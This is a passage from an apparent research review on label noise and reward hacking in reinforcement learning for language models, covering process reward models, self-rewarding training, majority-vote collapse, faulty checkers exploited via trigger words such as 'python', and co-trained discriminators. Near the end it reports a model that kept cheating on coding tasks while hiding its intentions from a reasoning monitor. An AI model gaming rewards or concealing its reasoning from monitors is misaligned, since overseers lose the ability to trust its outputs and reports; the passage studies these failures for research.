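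Relabelling carries the usual risk of reinforcing a model's own mistakes. Xie and colleagues justify it on the grounds that little noise remains after filtering, but about 31% of the filtered labels from their chosen labelling model disagreed with human labels. The method still worked, perhaps because the reward model's mistakes differed from those in the labels. They did not train a policy against the reward model, so it was not tested on outputs optimised to score well under it.

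### Reward models updated from outcomes

Other methods use outcome labels instead of step labels to update a process reward model during training. The best-known is PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and others introduced in 2025. Its reward model is a second language model that scores each token with the log ratio DPO uses for whole responses. Each of the policy's latest responses is labeled only by whether it reached the right answer.

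For a single step, an outcome label works like the any-success rule with one attempt. It marks a correct step as bad with probability 1 − p and a wrong step as good with probability r. Over the four rows of the first table, false negatives fall from 90% to 20% and false positives rise from 1% to 30%. These are the same directions as before, but the balanced error falls throughout, from 46% to 25%. It would rise only if r, the policy's chance of recovering from a wrong step, grew faster than p, its chance of finishing from a correct one.

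EurusPRM, a pair of reward models trained on outcome labels, shows the expected excess of false negatives. In the ProcessBench results that Ding and colleagues compiled, these models recognised only 42% and 44% of the fully correct solutions to school maths problems, while a model trained on rollout labels recognised 96%. EurusPRM did better on flawed olympiad solutions, finding the first error in about a quarter of them, compared with 7% for the rollout-trained model. These figures also depend on the cut-off between good and bad scores. Both EurusPRM models were fixed checkpoints, so the comparison concerns the kind of label, not online updating.

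PRIME compared a frozen reward model with updated ones. The frozen model became worse at predicting outcomes as the policy trained, while the updated ones stayed more accurate. The frozen discriminator in adversarial distillation failed in a similar way. Later co-training methods such as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* also keep updating the reward model. In all these cases, the fresh labels contain information from outside the policy, either from an answer key or a teacher. Comparing fresh labels with frozen ones gives a different result when the policy is the only source of information.

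### Answers that the model grades itself

In self-rewarding training, one language model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains with DPO to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model this way for four rounds and found that the difference in quality between the two answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. The model's internal representations of them also became more similar. They prove that the DPO gradient vanishes as those representations converge.

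A smaller gap should also make the labels less reliable. If the gap started at 2 reward units and the model made mistakes at the Bradley–Terry rate, a ninefold reduction would raise the share of reversed labels from 12% to 44%. These percentages are hypothetical, because Wang and colleagues tracked the gap but not the accuracy of the labels. The model kept learning as the gap shrank. Its win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose in every round, from 11.0% to 19.7%, although its score on another benchmark dipped in the last round.

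Their remedy separates the two answers in time:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers, and the current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected one is the lowest-scoring answer from either model, which is often an old one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If its best one scores higher than the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place.
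4. The current model trains on the revised pairs.

Two rounds of the full method took about as much computation as four ordinary rounds and reached a win rate of 29.4%. Four rounds with old rejected answers but without the future model reached 29.1%, so the old answers accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The future model added more under length-controlled scoring, raising the win rate from 25.7% to 27.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding scored 19.9% on that measure. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the win rate without length control only from 32.9% to 33.7%.

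The label "better than the initial model's answer" becomes more reliable as the policy improves, as with the anchor in T-SPIN. However, the method does not correct the model's own biases as a judge. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-scoring with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, both their method and the ordinary one improved, so label quality still mattered.

### Majority votes

When answers are short, a model can label them by vote. *TTRL* (2025) rewards the responses that give the most common final answer, a rule that *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* analysed.

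Two kinds of accuracy are easy to confuse here. Label accuracy is the share of questions on which the majority is right, while reward accuracy is the share of responses that get the reward they deserve. On a set of contest problems, *TTRL* began with a label accuracy of 37% and a reward accuracy of 92%. The paper calls the difference a "lucky hit": if wrong answers are scattered, a wrong label still correctly gives zero to most of them. When the label is wrong,

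reward accuracy on that question = 1 − share of the majority answer − share of the right answer

If every question had equal weight, the majority answer and the right answer together would have made up only about 13% of the responses to the mislabelled questions at the start. As training concentrates the responses on one answer, they lose the variety that kept reward accuracy above label accuracy. If the policy always gave the same answer to a given question, the two accuracies would be equal.

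*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tracked these quantities over longer runs. A small Qwen3 model trained on majority votes for about 17,000 maths problems at first kept up with one trained on true answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell. Even the most stable settings collapsed after around 1,000 steps.

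Label accuracy depends on the questions as well as the policy. In *AERO* (2026), the model also generates its own questions, which become harder each round, and label accuracy falls. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), label accuracy on a pool of unlabelled questions rises over three rounds. The table lists the available measurements.

| Source | Training | Accuracy over time |
|---|---|---|
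| *TTRL* | Contest problems | Labels: 37% at first, then rarely above 50%. Rewards: 92% at first, then above 75% |
| He and colleagues | Distilled Qwen model, 1.5 billion parameters, 17,000 problems | Rewards: above 80% throughout |
| He and colleagues | Base Qwen2.5 model of the same size, same problems | Rewards: near 0 by step 200 |
| He and colleagues | 32 problems with mostly wrong initial majorities | Labels: one or two correct at a few early steps, 0 after step 100 |
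| *AERO* | New, harder questions each round | Labels: down to 35% by the fifth round |
| *Easy Samples Are All You Need* | Unlabelled question pool, three rounds | Labels: rising steadily |

### Why a stable majority does not explain collapse

He and colleagues describe the early gains as sharpening. With a KL penalty of strength β, fully optimising the voting reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). The policy then settles on the majority answer whether or not it is right, as in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. The proof by He and colleagues, however, assumes that the majority answer never changes.

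But a policy that settled on its initial majority answers would be as accurate as its initial majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single response. Sharpening each question separately can therefore explain the rise, but not a fall to almost zero, which requires the majority answers to change.

Several experiments suggest how self-training fails. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on a similar set of about 17,000 problems. Test accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps. When it fell, the voting reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a consistent wrong answer in the answer box, but the reasoning before it stayed largely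 intact. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a model that answered each of 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter mostly settled on the same letter for all of them.

A model that gives the same answer in every sample wins the vote on every question without solving any. The label errors from this reward hacking are almost all false positives, meaning wrong answers labeled correct. Correct answers that lose the vote are false negatives, but they become rare because training makes the model less likely to give them.

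The number of training problems affects whether the policy learns this shortcut. In He and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed in none of the three runs on 32 problems and in every run on 512. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with few problems, the policy's sampled answers to each one soon agree, after which the reward no longer changes the policy. But training on small sets can also collapse. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained five models on six benchmarks. On the AIME 2025 contest, which has only 30 problems, all four methods they tested collapsed with the two models that started below 1% accuracy.

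### High noise without collapse, and frozen labels

In the run with 32 mislabelled problems, a high error rate was not enough to cause collapse. Every majority label in training was wrong after step 100, yet accuracy improved on two other sets of contest problems. He et al. think the policy learned the wrong answers as isolated facts while becoming more decisive on other problems.

As a control, Shafayat and colleagues computed majority labels once, from the original model, and trained against those fixed labels, so the labels' error rate could not change. Training stayed stable and reached about the same performance as the best run with updated labels. Since both methods began with votes from the same model, the initial noise cannot explain the collapse. The collapse occurred because the policy could change its own labels. Updating helped PRIME because its answer key stayed the same as the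 policy changed.

The control does not show that the rising error rate causes the collapse, because freezing the labels also removes the reward for a shared answer. A further test could replace the frozen labels with ones whose error rate rises as it did in a collapsing run. If training still did not collapse, the cause would be the feedback rather than the noise.

### What more votes can and cannot fix

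Wang and colleagues split the error of a majority vote into two parts. The policy's most likely answer may be wrong, or a finite sample may miss the most likely answer. For a question with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the most likely answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let V be the chance that the sample misses it. Then

chance of a wrong label = B + (1 − 2B)V

More samples reduce V but leave B unchanged. If each response is right 60% of the time, the majority vote is right 68% of the time with 5 responses and about 88% with 33. If each response is right 40% of the time, the same increase lowers the vote's accuracy from 32% to about 12%.

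Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, makes smaller updates on questions where the vote is split. It also saves the responses when they all agree on a question, and trains on them again if the majority answer later changes. In 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, it matched or beat the best of three earlier methods. It collapsed in 2 of the 30, compared with 3 for *TTRL* and 11 for a method that rewards confidence. But it cannot tell whether a confident majority is right or wrong.

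Correcting those majorities requires outside information. *TRUER* (2026) trains a corrector on some labelled questions from another source, with emphasis on wrong majority answers and right minority answers. This improves reward accuracy and narrows the gap to training on true answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check popular answers before a wrong one can gain more votes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. However, the survey notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

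*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* reports some runs in which an exploration bonus was strong enough to keep a varied policy from collapsing but too weak to reverse a collapse that had already happened. Adding such a bonus from the start is therefore safer than waiting for test accuracy to fall.

A model can also provide useful labels by itself if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues trained models to combine given numbers into a target value and to verify their own solutions. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the verifier, then recovered and stayed above 50%. The true reward kept rising throughout. Such a verifier can drift only so far, because the policy cannot change the correct result of a calculation.

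### Which error grows in each loop

The arithmetic and experiments suggest the directions below for a typical run. For self-rewarding training, the direction is inferred from the shrinking quality gap.

| Loop | Error that grows | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation | False negatives | Every policy sample gets a negative label, and more of them are good |
| Iterated RLHF | Reversed preferences | The two responses become closer in quality |
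| Step labels from rollouts | False positives, while false negatives fall | The policy recovers from more wrong steps |
| Online reward model with outcome labels | False positives on steps, while false negatives fall | More responses succeed despite a wrong step |
| Self-rewarding training | Reversed preferences | Chosen and rejected answers grow alike |
| Majority votes | False positives | Responses concentrate on wrong majority answers, sometimes one answer for every question |

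## Reward hacking with and without label noise

The errors that grow in each training loop might make a learned reward easier to exploit. They might also result from exploitation, or grow alongside it for unrelated reasons. An experiment could distinguish these explanations only by changing how the label noise shifts over time while holding everything else fixed.

### What a causal test would hold fixed

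Suppose a researcher trains three reward models on a policy's samples. The share of wrong labels rises steadily from 0 to 40% in the first run, stays at 20% in the second and falls steadily from 40% to 0 in the third. If every stage of every run uses the same number of samples, the three runs contain the same total number of wrong labels. A difference in reward hacking would then suggest that the timing of the errors matters.

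The policy's drift is harder to hold fixed, because the policies diverge as soon as their rewards differ. One solution is to record a single policy's samples during training and fit every reward model to them in the same order, changing only the labels. The researcher could then train a fresh policy against each reward model and compare the policies' true rewards at the same KL divergence from the starting point. In this setup, a reward model can't influence the samples it is later trained on, so testing that effect would require a second experiment in which each reward model trains on samples from its own policy.

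Oracle Filtering and PURL each changed several things at once, so they don't meet this standard. Experiments that vary one factor can still rule out some explanations.

### Hacking a frozen reward model

Overoptimisation can occur even when labels are correct and do not change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed it with frozen reward models trained on noise-free labels. Under their formula for best-of-n sampling, the gold score returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks.

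Wang and colleagues describe later work that found the same pattern elsewhere. In a study of DPO and related methods by Rafailov and others, quality fell at high KL divergence, in some cases before training had gone through the data once. Reward models that reason before giving a score beat simpler ones on validation data, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them.

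*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, includes a more recent example. In one of the studies, the reward was a frozen model's confidence in the policy's answer, and the policy learned to exploit it after about 100 steps.

So reward hacking can occur without any shift in label noise. Refitting on apparently noise-free labels does not remove it completely either, since slight overoptimisation remained after four rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. A shift in noise could still make hacking start sooner or do more damage.

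### Random errors at a fixed rate

Experiments with automatic checkers offer the best control over noise, because the researcher can start with an accurate checker and add errors to it. Rad and colleagues combine the two error rates into one number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0. Let w be the share of a policy's answers to a prompt that are wrong. For training with GRPO, they derive

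rate of change of w = −η × J × w²(1 − w)² / σ

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the checker's rewards for that prompt. If J is positive, w falls towards 0. If J is negative, w rises towards 1. They summarise this as noise changing the rate of learning but not its fate, as long as J stays above zero. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps.

The delay can be much longer near the end of training. With a perfect checker, w eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but any false negatives slow this to 1/t. By their formulas, training with a checker that has 20% false negatives and no false positives takes about 2.5 times as long as with a perfect one to bring wrong answers down to 1%, and 25 times as long to reach 0.01%. In a run of fixed length, such a delay looks like a lower maximum accuracy.

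Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The equation can explain why false positives lowered the score more. When 80% of answers are wrong, a checker with only false negatives gives σ = 0.24 at J = 0.3, and one with only false positives gives 0.43, so learning is 1.8 times as fast with false negatives. When 80% of answers are right, the two values swap, and false negatives slow learning more.

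The equation also gives a prediction for shifting noise. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by σ. Without it, the equation becomes

dw / [w²(1 − w)²] = −η × J(t) × dt

Integrating both sides shows that the final w depends only on the starting point and the total of J over training. A run with J = 0.6 throughout should therefore end at the same w as a run in which J falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.2. So for random errors in the reward, the order of the J values should not matter if their average is fixed. Dividing by σ makes the order matter somewhat, because false negatives do more harm late in training than early. The prediction does not directly apply to a learned reward model, which can turn wrong labels into lasting errors in its scores.

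### Wrong answers that the model already believes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a much less reassuring conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with the same model's wrong answers as the reference answers. An earlier team had meant this dataset to contain only wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% were right and removed them.

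Training on the remaining 12,769 problems gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of contest problems. The average drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Zhu and Kang found human errors in 372 of the 600 examples they checked from a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Across five models, training on the uncorrected examples gave accuracy 5.7–12.1% lower than training on the corrected ones.

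The two sides of this dispute are closer on moderate noise than their titles suggest. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lv and others, who flipped the rewards on 40% of questions and saw MATH-500 accuracy fall from 75.9% to 72.0%. Zhu and Kang found a loss of just over 3 points when 50% of answers were wrong. The loss in Lv and others' experiment looks minor because their model started at 4.8%. Rad and colleagues' claim about the final outcome also assumes unlimited training without a KL penalty, and their noisy runs ended below the clean one.

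The studies also differ in the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi reconcile Zhu and Kang's losses with Lv and others' result by distinguishing random flips from wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang differ from Rad and colleagues in the same way. Random flips reward a different response each time, so their effects tend to cancel out. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up, and in Zhu and Kang's experiments the model was already inclined to make that mistake. The average training reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers than on the right ones. A correction method for noisy rewards also failed to recover the lost accuracy, even with the true error rates, because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

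J does not describe this case well. If every reference answer is wrong, no correct answer earns a reward, so J is negative wherever the policy gives the labelled wrong answer, and the theory would predict collapse. Instead, the model ended at or slightly below the accuracy of one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, probably because the theory treats each prompt separately, whereas what a network learns on one problem, such as clear formatting, carries over to others. When the reference answers were random numbers, which the model could rarely match, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model.

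### Errors that a policy can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compare error types most directly, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, and introduced known errors into an otherwise perfect checker. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some feature of the question or response. Gupta and Joshi add that a systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce the feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

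| Fault in the checker | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 20% or 50% of the rewards for right or wrong answers | Random | Delay, with a lower final score for OLMo at 50% false negatives |
| Rejects right answers in a common maths format | Systematic false negative | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Systematic false negative | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Exploitable false positive | Plateau |
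| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Exploitable false positive | Plateau at 64.3% accuracy |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Exploitable false positive | Collapse to 0.6% accuracy |

With the perfect checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. The policies learned to avoid the systematic false negatives. When the checker rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

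The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. "Certainly" can open a normal solution, but with "python" the policy wrote code it could not run and then invented the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the trigger's conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared, because the accurate part of the reward worked against them.

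A low starting error rate did not prevent a bad training outcome. The checker that accepted near misses accepted them both above and below the right answer. When Egashira and colleagues restricted it to one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start but training ended worse, probably because the reward now pushed the policy's answers consistently too high or too low.

These results also show that hacking can cause the error rate to rise. The checker's rule never changed, yet with near misses its false-positive rate climbed to almost 100% by about step 50, because the policy had moved to answers the checker wrongly accepted. Hacking also caused the reward to collapse, since the checker then accepted nearly everything and left the policy almost nothing to learn from.

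Checkers with natural faults behave similarly, according to Gupta and Joshi's synthesis. One policy learned to exploit a language-model judge that approved of reasoning-style openings, and 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". Five of ten training runs against another judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses. By contrast, a set of incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems, and false positives did not increase over 800 steps, apparently because the policy had learned no general way to trigger them.

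Gupta and Joshi group the wrong answers from Zhu and Kang's experiment with those unit tests, as errors the policy cannot exploit. This is hard to reconcile with the 149% higher reward. The policy did exploit the errors, but it had to do so one question at a time. "python" earned a reward on every question, which may be why it did so much more damage.

Random errors can also cause serious damage. A Llama model with eight billion parameters collapsed when Lv and others flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4. Most of the evidence for robustness comes from Qwen models, which are used in 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy. Entirely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped, but one possible explanation is that the model had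 memorised test problems.

#### Alternating with an accurate checker

Egashira and colleagues also ran the closest thing to an experiment on noise schedules, replacing the faulty checker with the accurate one on some training steps. When they used the accurate checker on one step in ten, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. With the "python" fault, training still collapsed at that frequency, though a little more slowly. Using the accurate checker on every second step prevented the collapse.

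In most of these runs, the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything and had little further effect, while the policy kept learning arithmetic from the accurate one.

This doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, because runs with more accurate steps also have less noise on average. A cleaner version would give every run 250 accurate steps and 250 faulty ones, and vary only whether they alternate or come in two blocks.

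### A reward model that is still learning

So far the reward rule has stayed fixed while the policy changed. In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the reward model is learning too. Their policy moves a small window over a cluttered image to find a handwritten digit. A discriminator predicts the digit from what the window has shown, and the policy's reward rises with the discriminator's confidence in the correct digit. Both models start untrained and learn together.

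In the key experiment, the researchers froze the discriminator from a finished training run and used it to reward a new policy. The new policy learned faster and reached higher accuracy than one rewarded by a discriminator still in training. The paper uses "reward hacking" to mean this replacement of the reward source by the researchers, not any exploitation of the reward by the policy.

The labels in this task are correct because the true digit is known. The reward is noisy only because the discriminator is not yet fully trained. But the swap changes both the discriminator's quality and whether it keeps changing, so it cannot show that the changing itself does harm. A fairer control would be to save the discriminator at each stage of one run and replay those versions in order while training a new policy. The new policy's reward would be just as noisy and change just as much, but it would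 not respond to that policy.

The result also doesn't transfer easily to adversarial imitation. Here the policy and the discriminator have the same objective, a recognisable digit, so a finished discriminator provides the best possible reward. In GAIL they compete, and an ideal discriminator from a finished run is useless as a reward. In adversarial distillation, a discriminator frozen early in training failed sooner than one that kept training. Across these experiments, it seems to matter more whether the reward model has trained on the kinds of samples it must score than whether it is frozen.

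Li and colleagues reduced the noise by changing the reward formula. Their original reward used the logarithm of the discriminator's probability, which exaggerates small errors when that probability is low. A change from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the logarithm by 0.69, as much as a change from 0.4 to 0.8. Replacing the logarithm with a clipped linear function of the probability made training more stable and led to better policies on all their tasks.

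Evidence on rewards based on a model's own confidence is mixed. In the study where the frozen scorer failed near step 100, one that updated with the policy lasted all 150 steps. Gupta and Joshi note that longer runs with such rewards collapsed elsewhere, so updating may have only delayed the failure.

### Training against the policy's samples as a remedy

If a policy can exploit whatever a reward model has not seen, training the reward model on the policy's samples should help, even if some of the labels are wrong. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) tried this with a model that plays chords to accompany a live melody. Its main reward came from several reward models that judge how well the chords fit the melody. The policy learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything. Neither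 a KL penalty nor a rule against playing the same chord more than four times in a row prevented this.

The team added a discriminator that trains on chord sequences from real songs as positives and the policy's own sequences as negatives. The policy receives the usual GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), on top of the main one. Training has two phases:

1. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator updates once for every five policy updates.
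2. After that, it updates only if its average reward to the policy over the last three policy updates is above 1.0.

The threshold happens to limit the harm from mislabelled successes. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to D of about 0.63, while a discriminator that can't distinguish the two sources gives a reward of 0.69. Once the policy's chords reach the threshold, the discriminator stops training, so it can't then memorise which of two equally good sequences came from a real song. The team also softened the labels slightly to reduce overfitting.

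An otherwise identical model without the discriminator produced chords that fitted the melody but varied little. With the discriminator, the chords were more varied and fitted at least as well, both on the test melodies and on a dataset the team had kept out of training. This is good evidence that the discriminator reduced this hack, although the measure of variety relied on part of one of the reward models. Comparing the discriminator with a frozen copy of itself would show whether it had to keep learning.

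Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems and gave the new one the highest average ratings on all three questions. Its lead over an earlier system trained without a discriminator was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and for the musician's sense of control, but not for how well the chords matched. The earlier system also used less training data and had no entropy bonus, so the ratings do not isolate the discriminator's effect.

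A negative label on a good chord sequence probably did little harm, because a second reward measured performance on the task itself, as in Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment.

#### Negatives that are reliably worse

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) avoid mislabelled successes by not using the policy's samples. They damage ordinary responses with typos, swapped words or unrelated sentences, and penalise the reward model if the damaged version scores higher than the original. They also train it to withstand small changes to its internal representation of the text. A randomly damaged response is almost never better than the original, so these labels stay correct however good the policy becomes.

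The training made a three-billion-parameter reward model less vulnerable to attack. Simple edits to a rejected response could raise its score above the preferred response's score in 93.3% of cases before the training and 62.7% after. The average number of edits, counting failed attacks as 512, rose from 98 to 276. Attacks that swapped in plausible words still succeeded 97% of the time.

The team then froze the reward models and trained policies against them. The policies trained against the hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point. On 1,774 prompts, a language-model judge preferred the answers of an eight-billion-parameter policy trained with medium-strength hardening about 46% of the time, and those of a policy trained with the ordinary reward model 40–43% of the time. The rest were ties.

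These gains are modest. Tamber and colleagues had no true reward to check against and inferred less hacking from the combination of better answers and less drift. A policy that drifts less may do better for that reason alone, so a comparison at equal KL divergence would be more convincing. Still, even the most strongly hardened reward model produced better policies than the ordinary one, although it predicted held-out preferences slightly worse. This agrees with the checker experiments, where the location of the errors mattered more than their number.

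#### Shared errors

The main objection to co-training is that the policy and the reward model may settle on the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that, without outside information, the two can converge on shortcuts that both accept. Their clearest evidence comes from URPO, a method in which one model both writes and scores answers. Training on self-generated rewards often failed to make the model a reliable judge unless it was also trained on human preferences. They also describe an experiment in which Baker and others used a monitor that read a model's written reasoning to penalise cheating on coding tasks. The model continued to cheat but learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning.

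The objection is weaker for the music system, because its positives come from real songs that the policy cannot change. But its discriminator receives only the chords, not the melody. If the policy found chords that looked natural on their own but clashed with the melody, and they still got high scores from the main reward models, further discriminator training would not correct the error. Detecting that kind of failure requires a judge outside the training loop, such as the musicians.
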